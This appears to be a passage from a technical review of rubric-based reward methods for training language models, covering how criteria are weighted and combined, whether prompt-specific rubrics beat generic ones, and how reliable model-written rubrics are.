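Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge combine the criteria itself. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" in place of numerical weights, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This method, which they call implicit aggregation, produced their best results overall. They say fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle. A developer can't tell from a single rating which criteria lowered it. The rating also has only ten possible values, so with 16 rollouts per prompt some must tie.

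### From the reward to the policy

In GRPO, a criterion that every rollout meets adds the same amount to every reward and then cancels out, whatever its weight. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group, across three models and four datasets.

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* samples two responses to each prompt and computes each one's average score across the checklist items, weighted by importance. It keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, since training on two nearly identical responses teaches the policy little. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

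Because this filter uses scores on single items while the preference depends on the average, two responses with opposite strengths can pass the filter even if their averages are almost equal. Noise in the judge's scores may then determine which one the policy learns to imitate.

### Different omissions, same score

The earlier question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient shows how such a tie can arise. The table lists the rubric's criteria with the generator's weights and the weights Gunjal and colleagues used instead to train their weighted-sum version. The table counts the pitfall as a positive criterion.

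| Criterion | Label | Generator's weight | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the correction should be partial | Important | 4 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation steps | Important | 3 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 2 | 0.3 |
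| Avoids the pitfall about overcorrection | Pitfall | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 23 | 5.3 |

Suppose one response meets every criterion except the recommended dose. Another gives the dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the remark about the base deficit. Both score 18/23 (about 0.78) with the generator's weights and 4.3/5.3 (about 0.81) with the training weights, even though only the second gives the dose the user asked for.

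If a complete response (23/23) and one that omits the dose, the steps and the remark (13/23) are added to make a group of four, the advantages are about 1.4 for the complete response, −1.4 for the worst one, and exactly 0 for the two that tie. GRPO therefore doesn't learn to prefer the tied response with the dose over the one without it. In DPO, this pair would easily pass the filter because the two responses differ completely on the dose.

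Larger weights can solve this. The five non-essential criteria have a total weight of 13, so the dose would need a weight above 13 for its omission to lower the score more than failing all five, but the template for these rubrics allows at most 5.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the same weakness affects real training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, about whether the response makes the right decision for the user. Training with a weighted sum as the reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

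The researchers attribute this to differences in how hard the criteria are for the policy to satisfy. A weighted sum adds a fixed amount for each criterion met, however hard it is to meet. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water have the same weight, the policy gains as much from the reminder, which is far easier to produce. As a check, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice took away only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed the score.

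### Vetoes, groups and all-or-nothing scoring

Several other rules make an unmet essential criterion harder to offset. The next table applies some of them to the two bicarbonate responses. The numbers are illustrative and use the generator's weights, except where a rule ignores weights.

| Rule | Omits the dose | Omits the steps and the base-deficit remark |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.78 | 0.78 |
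| Equal weights | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Veto for essential criteria | 0 | 0.78 |
| Two groups: calculation and treatment | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |

A veto sets the reward to zero when the response fails a critical criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, then replaces the sum with 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria are only partly satisfied. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, applies a veto to pitfalls instead. A confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and for all positive criteria.

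In the table, only the veto for essential criteria ranks the bicarbonate responses correctly, but it also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the rubric. A response with a different but equally defensible dose would score 0.78 under the weighted sum but receive no reward under the veto. A veto is therefore safest for criteria that the developer has good reason to trust.

Grouping is a milder approach. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides the rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. A group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

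$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in S_k} q_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is the sum of their absolute weights, and $q_j$ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. An easy criterion now adds little to the reward unless the response is also likely to meet the rest of its group. Each group also has a failure clause describing something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, the judge reads one description of the group, including this clause, and returns one verdict.

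The result depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the four criteria about calculation form one group and the three about treatment form another, the response without the dose scores higher, 0.57 to 0.43, because the other response omits the steps and loses all credit for the calculation group. Moving the criteria for the steps and the base-deficit remark into a third group reverses the order. The response without the dose then scores 0.57 and the other scores 0.78.

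To isolate the effect of the combining rule, the researchers kept the wording of the medical criteria and changed only how they combined the verdicts. Grouping the criteria recovered a third of the appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Changing the weights did not prevent the loss. The full method, with rewritten groups and failure clauses, beat the weighted sum on both measures, with scores of 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. But its appropriateness was still below the untrained model's 54.1, and it recovered about the same share of the loss as the much simpler whole-list score. A model judged both measures, so it is uncertain whether physicians would agree.

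All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 to a response that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rewarding the fraction of criteria met and with a hybrid of the two. On its benchmark of complex instructions, the model trained with all-or-nothing rewards scored 58.1, compared with 55.7 for the hybrid and 53.6 for the fraction. The benchmark favors all-or-nothing rewards because it also counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion.

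That standard suits this benchmark, whose criteria come from the user's explicit instructions, but under the bicarbonate rubric a response would get 0 for leaving out an optional remark. All-or-nothing rewards can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If the policy has an independent 60% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, about 3% of rollouts meet all seven, and about 63% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no successful one.

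Partial credit can also increase the number of responses that meet every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of He and colleagues' data, with the normalized sum as the reward. On 81 other prompts, the number of such responses rose from 21 to 30. But they also used those prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints, so the true gain is probably smaller.

None of these rules accounts for how one criterion depends on another. For example, a response that reaches the right dose through a wrong formula can still get full credit for the dose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies between criteria for each prompt. It uses the graph to adjust the probability that the response really met each criterion before applying the weights.

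### How much the weights matter

Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of their rubrics to see which ones helped. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that o3-mini had written from reference answers, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts. The trained model scored 37.2% both with the full rubrics and without the pitfall criteria. It scored 38.8% without the category labels, which indicate how important each criterion is, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

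Including more criteria therefore seems to have helped, but labeling their importance does not. The 1.6-point gain from removing the labels is too small to show that they do harm. Another policy in the paper, trained in nearly the same way with the same kind of rubrics, scored 35.9%, so differences of this size could come from variation between training runs.

The finding is surprising because equal weights make the bicarbonate example worse, scoring the response without the dose 0.86 and the one with it 0.71. One likely explanation is that most criteria get the same verdict across a group, so their weights have no effect in a sum. Another is that the generator assigns the importance labels, which may not match the judgment of the physicians who wrote HealthBench. The experiment did not test weights from physicians, and an average over 1,000 conversations can hide a few dangerous omissions.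 The experiment supports working on the list of criteria before fine-tuning their weights.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues drop the assigned weights altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from item response theory, a statistical approach to exams in which a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. They treat each criterion as an exam question and each rollout as a student. If rollout $i$ has quality $z_i$, the probability that it meets criterion $j$ is

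$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. The method works as follows:

1. A small network reads the prompt and the text of each criterion and predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$.
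2. The judge gives a yes or no for each rollout on each criterion.
3. The method finds the value of $z_i$ that best explains the rollout's verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around 0.
4. This value becomes the rollout's reward in GRPO.
5. The network updates its predictions from the new verdicts as the policy changes.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria with difficulties of 0 and 2 and equal discrimination, and the normal distribution in step 3 has a variance of 1. A rollout that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.43, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets about 0.61. A sum with equal weights would give both rollouts 0.5.

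Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets of questions with rubrics, using eight rollouts per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Averaged over the datasets, the policy met about 75.1% of the criteria, compared with about 73.4% for one trained with GRPO on the weighted sum. On the medical and scientific datasets, the gains were mostly on criteria that were difficult for the starting model.

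The evidence for a general improvement is weak. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7 points could partly reflect chance. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two other models tested. On HealthBench and another outside benchmark, the gains were between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

The method also doesn't guarantee that the most important criterion counts most. If all seven bicarbonate criteria had the same difficulty and discrimination, the response without the dose would get the higher reward, because it meets six criteria and the other response meets five. The model also assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each criterion, which isn't true when criteria conflict, as when a user wants an explanation that is both thorough and very short.

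## Whether prompt-specific criteria train better models than fixed ones

The case for prompt-specific criteria is an argument with four steps:

1. Prompts differ in what makes a response good.
2. A judge that scores every response on the same axes has to guess what each prompt requires, and sometimes guesses wrong.
3. Criteria written for the prompt spare the judge this guess, so its scores become more precise.
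4. A policy trained on more precise scores becomes a better model.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is less certain because the rubric generator now has to guess in place of the judge. It guesses once, before training, and the judge applies that guess to every rollout. This makes the scores more consistent, but if the generator misreads a prompt, the error affects all of that prompt's rollouts in the same way, whereas a judge's separate mistakes may partly cancel out. The fourth step fails if imprecise scores weren't limiting the policy's improvement, for instance because the fixed axes would have ranked the rollouts in the same order.

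### Whether criteria improve the judge's scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested the third step directly. They took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each with a clinician-approved response, and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version of each response, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle error. Judge models of several sizes then rated both responses from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric. Judges of every size rated the approved response higher more often when they had a rubric, and the smaller judges improved most. That fits the argument, since a weak model is presumably worse at guessing what a prompt requires.

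The test may have been easier than it looks. The rubrics that improved accuracy most were written from reference answers, and the approved responses are the obvious references for these prompts. If the researchers used them, the generator wrote its criteria from the same response that the judge was supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without a reference don't have this problem, and they also improved accuracy, but by less.

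The effect on training was more uneven. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges, each with and without rubrics. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The gain was 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter version, 0.8 with the 32-billion-parameter version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics helped most with the weakest judge, but the gains with the other three had no clear relation to the judge's size.

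### Checklists compared with fixed axes

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* contains the main comparison with fixed axes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses, using five different sources of scores to decide which response was better. Three of them used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct:

- For the single score, the judge rated the whole response from 0 to 100. The prompt was almost the same as the one for checklist items, and the researchers again averaged 25 samples.
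- For the fixed axes, it rated the response on UltraFeedback's four axes, and the researchers averaged the ratings.
- For the checklist, it scored each item separately, with help from verification programs.

The other two sources were Skywork and ArmoRM, reward models that other developers had trained on preference data. In the table, the FollowBench score is again the share of responses that meet every constraint. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores show how often a model judge preferred the response over GPT-4's.

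| Source of scores | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Single score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Four fixed axes | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

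Only training on the checklist improved the model on all five tests. It beat training on the fixed axes by 1.8 to 4.1 points, while training on the single score made the model worse on every test, sometimes only slightly. The same model judged in all three cases, so a better judge can't explain the difference.

Other things changed along with the criteria: the checklist generator had seen candidate responses, programs checked some items, and the judge made many more calls per response. The researchers also tested checklists that the generator wrote from the prompt alone, which removes the first of these advantages. The model trained with those still beat the one trained with fixed axes by 4.3 points on InFoBench and 2.3 on IFEval, but by only 0.2 on FollowBench. Writing criteria for each prompt therefore explains only part of the advantage, and on FollowBench nearly all of it came from showing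 the generator how models fail.

The FollowBench figure for the fixed axes is also doubtful. The paper reports an average of 72.6, but its results for the test's five difficulty levels average 70.1. The results for the last three levels are identical to those for the single score, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. If instead the levels are right and the average is wrong, the checklists written from the prompt alone scored 2.7 points higher than the axes.

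The checklist's advantage over the fixed axes also depends on the test. InFoBench and FollowBench grade each response against a list of requirements for its prompt, much as the checklists do, so they favor a policy trained to satisfy such lists. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole responses, the advantage is smaller and less stable. Adjusting the Arena-Hard results for style reduces it from 1.8 points to 0.5. Adjusting the AlpacaEval results for length reverses it, with 38.7 for the fixed axes and 37.1 for the checklist. The 4-point gap on IFEval is better evidence for checklists, because programs grade the responses and a judge's preferences can't affect the scores.

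The clearest support for the argument is the result on FollowBench's content constraints, where the checklist raised the model's score by 6.4 points, while Skywork lowered it by 7.2 and ArmoRM by 1.6. For example, a user asks how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's interest rate decision and adds that the answer should consider inflation. A response could ignore that requirement and still be an excellent essay about interest rates. The researchers suggest that checklists encourage the model to attend to the whole instruction.

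The researchers also give an example of a judge going wrong without criteria. When asked for a single score, the judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and the jumble of languages described earlier. When asked the checklist questions, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The difference is striking, but the researchers chose the example. Not knowing what the user wanted also doesn't explain the judge's mistake, because the prompt plainly asks for Spanish.

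### Where checklists did worse

The paper's title overstates its results. The Skywork reward model beat the checklist on AlpacaEval by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after adjusting for length, and was slightly better on Arena-Hard. In this experiment, a good reward model was the better choice for a developer who mainly cares about general conversation.

The reward models were also generally better at recognizing good responses. The table shows results for three categories of RewardBench, which measures how often a scoring method picks the better of two responses. For this test, the generator wrote the checklists without seeing any candidate responses.

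| Scoring method | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

If the checklist for a harmful request measures whether the response does what the user asked, a refusal would fail most items, which could explain the low safety score. The researchers say they did not design the method as a substitute for safety training.

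The other two columns cast doubt on the fourth step of the argument. Skywork picked the better response more often than the checklist in every category shown, yet the model trained with the checklist did better on three of the five tests. The researchers cite earlier work that also found a weak relation between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in training. More precise scores on a fixed set of responses therefore don't guarantee a better policy, since less accurate scores can train a better one if their mistakes matter less for the responses the policy produces.

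Results also depended on the starting model. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the checklist raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8. The checklist did better than fine-tuning on IFEval (46.2 against 43.1) and slightly better on InFoBench. On Arena-Hard, fine-tuning lowered the score from 19.6 to 8.8, while the checklist barely changed it (19.4). A model that can't yet follow instructions may learn more from seeing good responses than from choosing between two of its own.

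### Generic and specific rubrics in medicine

The ICLR 2026 version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The comparison is with training that uses a judge to rate each response from 1 to 10 without criteria. The gains in percentage points are smaller, since raising a score of 25% by 31% adds less than 8 points.

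These figures come from policies trained with GRPO from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version used implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one rating for the whole rubric. Comparing it with the plain rating is fair because both use the same scale. But the comparison doesn't show that the criteria had to be specific to the prompt, because any written criteria might have helped.

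Gunjal and colleagues therefore also trained a policy with the same four criteria for every prompt. The criteria were that the response be correct, answer all essential parts of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. The judge scored each one separately, and the reward was their unweighted average. To isolate the effect of specificity, this policy should be compared with those whose reward was a weighted sum of prompt-specific criteria, and the first version of the paper reports results for both. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy trained on generic criteria scored 24.7%, and two trained on weighted sums of prompt-specific criteria scored 25.6% and 29.8%. On GPQA-Diamond the order was reversed, with 34.8% for the generic criteria and 33.3% and 30.3% for the specific ones.

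Gunjal and colleagues conclude that effective training requires rubrics written for each prompt, because generic criteria miss what a prompt requires and how responses to it usually fail. The HealthBench results support this, although one of the two gaps is only 0.9 points. The GPQA-Diamond results don't, but they are weak evidence. The test has 198 questions, so the gaps amount to three and nine questions. It also grades only the final choice, so criteria about explanation or completeness can do little to help.

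A second comparison favors specific criteria more strongly. The policies were trained on HealthBench's own prompts, and the judge gave a single rating after reading the criteria. The score was 29.0% with the generic list and 37.2% with the full prompt-specific rubrics. Both used the same aggregation, so it can't explain the 8-point gap. However, the generator had read a reference answer before writing each specific rubric, while the generic list contained no information about any answer.

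### The contribution of the reference answer

Another experiment on the same prompts separates the effect of the criteria from that of the reference answer. The judge gives one overall rating in every row of the table, and the rows differ in what the judge reads besides the prompt and the response.

| What the judge reads | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
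| A rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric alone adds 8.1 points over the plain rating, and a reference alone adds 7.8. A rubric written from the reference adds 12 points, less than the roughly 16 expected if the two contributed independently, so they seem to supply some of the same information. A developer who already has reference answers would gain 4.2 points by turning them into rubrics, about a third of the 12-point gain.

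Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric written from the prompt is about as useful as a reference answer, which is valuable because many prompts have no reference answer. They say that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 32.4% instead of 32.0% for a policy trained with the same rubric generator, also without references, so their two figures for the same method differ by more than its claimed advantage. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics instead, the policy scored 31.1%, less than the policy trained with the reference alone.

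Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from references. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test's grading criteria, which one would expect to favor their rubrics. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that the model's rubrics are better, but the result suggests that criteria from a model with a good reference can replace expert criteria for this kind of training, at least as far as HealthBench can measure.

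The generic list scores 29.0%, about 5 points above the plain rating and 3 below the rubric written without a reference. Giving the judge some written criteria therefore accounts for more of the improvement than making them specific to the prompt, and the reference adds another 4 points. The 3-point gain from specificity is only a rough estimate, because the scores come from separate experiments and similar policies in the paper differ by more than a point.

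### Instruction following on larger and newer models

Medical questions often share the same requirements, such as accuracy and caution. Instructions vary much more, so by the argument above they should benefit more from specific criteria. He et al., a team mostly at Meta, tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than those in the earlier experiments. Their benchmark, AdvancedIF, has 1,645 conversations in three groups. The first contains single requests with six or more conditions, the second requires the model to follow instructions from earlier in the conversation, and the third requires it to follow a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions to the model. Experts wrote all the prompts and criteria, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

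For training, He and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of expert-written rubrics so that it could write criteria for new prompts. They trained another copy on human verdicts so that it could judge responses. With an all-or-nothing reward, the policy improved as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, earlier instructions | 51.0 | 56.4 |
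| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Among the three AdvancedIF groups, the model improved most on system prompts, which had the most criteria per conversation (9.8 on average) and the lowest initial score. It improved less on MultiChallenge, an outside test of long conversations, and had little room to improve on IFEval.

These results show that rubric training works on a large model, but not that it works better than the alternatives. He and colleagues compared the trained policy only with its starting point and with policies trained on other versions of their reward, not with one trained on generic criteria or an ordinary reward model. Some of the gain may also be due to the judge. Training the judge raised its agreement with human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728 on F1 (a score that balances missed and false positives), and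 a better judge might also have improved a policy trained on fixed criteria.

In its comparison of reward rules, the paper reports an average of 55.7 for the hybrid of all-or-nothing and fractional rewards, but the hybrid's scores for the three groups average 52.8, below the fractional reward's 53.6. With the recalculated average, performance no longer falls steadily as partial credit makes up more of the reward. The fractional reward also scored highest of the three rewards on earlier instructions, with 64.4 against 56.4 for all-or-nothing.

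When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a smaller model on some of the same expert criteria, its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Most of the improvement came from criteria about style, phrasing and format, and the trained model still failed some criteria about content and facts. The checklists, by contrast, had helped most with content constraints, so it isn't yet clear which kinds of instruction benefit most. Rao and Callison-Burch did not train a model on generic criteria either.

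*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on four more models. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts without seeing any responses. The reward combined the rubric score with an overall rating from the judge and, for prompts with exact constraints, the results of verification programs. The average score over five tests of instruction following and writing rose for every model, from 4.7 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8.7 points for Qwen3-4B. On the second version of Arena-Hard, GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, rising from 28.3 to 47.8. These gains are for the combined reward, so they don't measure what the rubrics contributed.

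Weng and colleagues also used their reward to pick the best response on a newer version of RewardBench. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the full reward raised the overall score from 66.3 for the judge alone to 78.1. The largest gain was in following precise instructions, from 34.4 to 53.8, where one would expect guessing to fail. With the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the overall gain was less than half as large, from 80.0 to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of a recent Skywork reward model. If a capable judge is better at working out what a prompt requires, explicit criteria may become less valuable as judges improve, although two judges are too few to establish a trend.

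### Four rewards on the same data

The best recent comparison of specific and generic criteria comes from Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview turn web documents into questions, each with a reference answer and a weighted rubric. This produced about 102,000 questions in ten subject areas, with 10.9 criteria per question on average. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same questions, using four different rewards:

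- an overall score from a judge with no criteria
- generic criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, the same for every question
- a score for similarity to the reference answer
- the weighted sum of the criteria written for the question

| Test | Overall score | Generic criteria | Reference answer | Specific criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
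| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.0 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 34.8 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 62.2 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
| HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.0 | 50.1 | 41.5 |
| WritingBench | 38.8 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | 34.2 | 45.7 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
| Average | 49.5 | 51.8 | 46.3 | 52.7 |

The specific criteria have the best average, but they lead the generic ones by only 0.9 points, and one test, IFEval, accounts for this lead. Without it, the generic criteria average 52.8 and the specific ones 52.3. The generic criteria were also at a disadvantage because they contained nothing from the source documents, while the generator wrote the specific ones together with a reference answer.

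Li, Bao and colleagues explain the IFEval result much as the argument would predict. IFEval's instructions call for different combinations of length, keywords and structure, which a general criterion such as clarity can't express. This is a plausible account of the test, but it doesn't fully explain what the policy learned in training. The training questions came from web documents, and the generator had instructions to write criteria about meaning, not exact wording, unless the task itself concerned format. The policy therefore seems to have learned a broader habit of doing what the question asks, and the experiment doesn't show how.

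The HealthBench result is the hardest to reconcile with *Rubrics as Rewards*. In that paper, policies trained on HealthBench's own prompts scored at least 7 points higher with prompt-specific rubrics than with a judge that had no criteria, although the gains were smaller in the experiment with four judges. In the ARES experiment, prompt-specific criteria came last, 3 points below a judge with no criteria and 4.5 below the generic list. One difference is that only about 14% of the ARES training questions concerned medicine. The ARES rubrics also mostly check the facts in one document. In one example, a response earns 10 points for identifying the virus HSV-1 and loses 10 for omitting the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. Practice with such facts may not help much with a frightened patient's question, for which HealthBench also rewards clear communication and attention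 to context. Generic criteria can reward those qualities on any question.

Another possible cause is the weighted sum, which did worse than a single rating in *Rubrics as Rewards* and lowered appropriateness in the medical experiment with RubricHub's criteria. ARES doesn't test a judge that reads the specific rubric and gives one rating, so it can't separate this cause from the first. The experiment also used one small policy and one judge, as Li, Bao and colleagues acknowledge.

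Fine-tuning the same base model on the ARES reference answers gave an average of 49.7, 3 points less than training on the rubrics, and 46.4 on IFEval. On FollowBench, by contrast, fine-tuning a base model worked better than training with checklists. One reason may be that the ARES policy learned from fresh rollouts throughout training, while the checklist policy learned from a fixed set of pairs.

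Based on these results, developers have the most reason to use prompt-specific criteria when prompts contain explicit conditions that vary from one to the next. For medical advice or writing, a short fixed list may work about as well, and it needs no rubric generator.

Good rubrics may also be less prompt-specific than the argument implies. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares a rubric generator before and after reinforcement learning, on prompts for which experts had written about six criteria each. Training led the generator to add criteria about general qualities and drop constraints tied to the prompt. Yet it covered more of the experts' criteria (2.2 per prompt, up from 1.6) and matched none on fewer prompts (7.3%, down from 23.8%). The matching may explain some of this gain, because a broad criterion can match an expert's more easily than a narrow one can.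 But if experts ask for general qualities even when they write for a single prompt, a fixed list already contains part of a good rubric, which would help explain why the generic criteria in ARES came so close.

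## How reliable model-written rubrics are

A policy can improve on a benchmark even if many of the rubrics used to train it contain mistakes, so training results are only indirect evidence of rubric quality. Checking the rubrics directly requires knowing what makes a rubric good. Most problems with rubrics are failures of validity, coverage, discrimination or stability.

### Four ways to fail

A criterion is valid if it checks something the prompt requires. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted generic Java code to convert any SQL query into a MongoDB query. A model-written rubric required specific libraries, such as JSqlParser, that the user had not mentioned. A good program that parsed the query another way would lose credit.

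Coverage means that a rubric includes every important requirement. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example of a rubric that lacks it. For a question about the capital of France, the rubric checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Discrimination means that better responses score higher than worse ones. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what it should contain, so a wrong definition passes as easily as a correct one.

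A rubric is stable if the same generator would produce much the same rubric on a second attempt. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) includes a rubric for a prompt about a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit. One criterion is that the response doesn't recommend waiting more than one to two hours for complications to resolve. Nothing in the prompt determines that limit, so the generator might choose a different one or leave it out on another attempt.

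A rubric can have some of these properties without the others. For example, if a generator omits the same requirement every time, its rubrics are stable but incomplete.

### Human and model criteria on the same responses

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets on chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety, each labeled with the better response. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the criteria that reflected a consensus, usually four to six per prompt. Each judge model picked the better response under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

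| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, while the other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5. Replacing the judge's rubric with the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points, about 26 on average, and the gap was almost as large for the strongest models as for GPT-4o-mini.

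Each judge did much better with the human rubric, so the judges' ability to apply criteria doesn't explain this gap. Human evaluators showed the same pattern. On a random sample of 100 pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. They did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's criteria helped or misled them.

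Zhang and colleagues had a model match the criteria in generated rubrics to the human criteria to find out what the generated rubrics lacked. Two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Of five methods of generating rubrics, TICK recovered the fewest human criteria, at 26%, and CheckEval, which starts from general criteria chosen by people, recovered the most, at 54%.

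Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, which is misleading because three of the methods wrote 13 to 15 criteria per prompt, while the human rubrics had about five. Even if a rubric of 15 had one exact match for each of the five human criteria, the other ten would count as hallucinations, a rate of 67%.

Another of their analyses suggests that most of the extra criteria were at least relevant. A model rated how necessary each criterion was to what the user wanted and gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. Invalid criteria are therefore somewhat more common in model-written rubrics, but missing criteria seem to be the bigger problem, because even the best method missed nearly half of the human-written ones.

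The missing criteria often concern whether the response should do what the user asked at all. The user with the SQL queries wanted code that would "handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric requires the response to say so and to state what its code supports. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases", so the judge rejected the response that correctly stated its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete.

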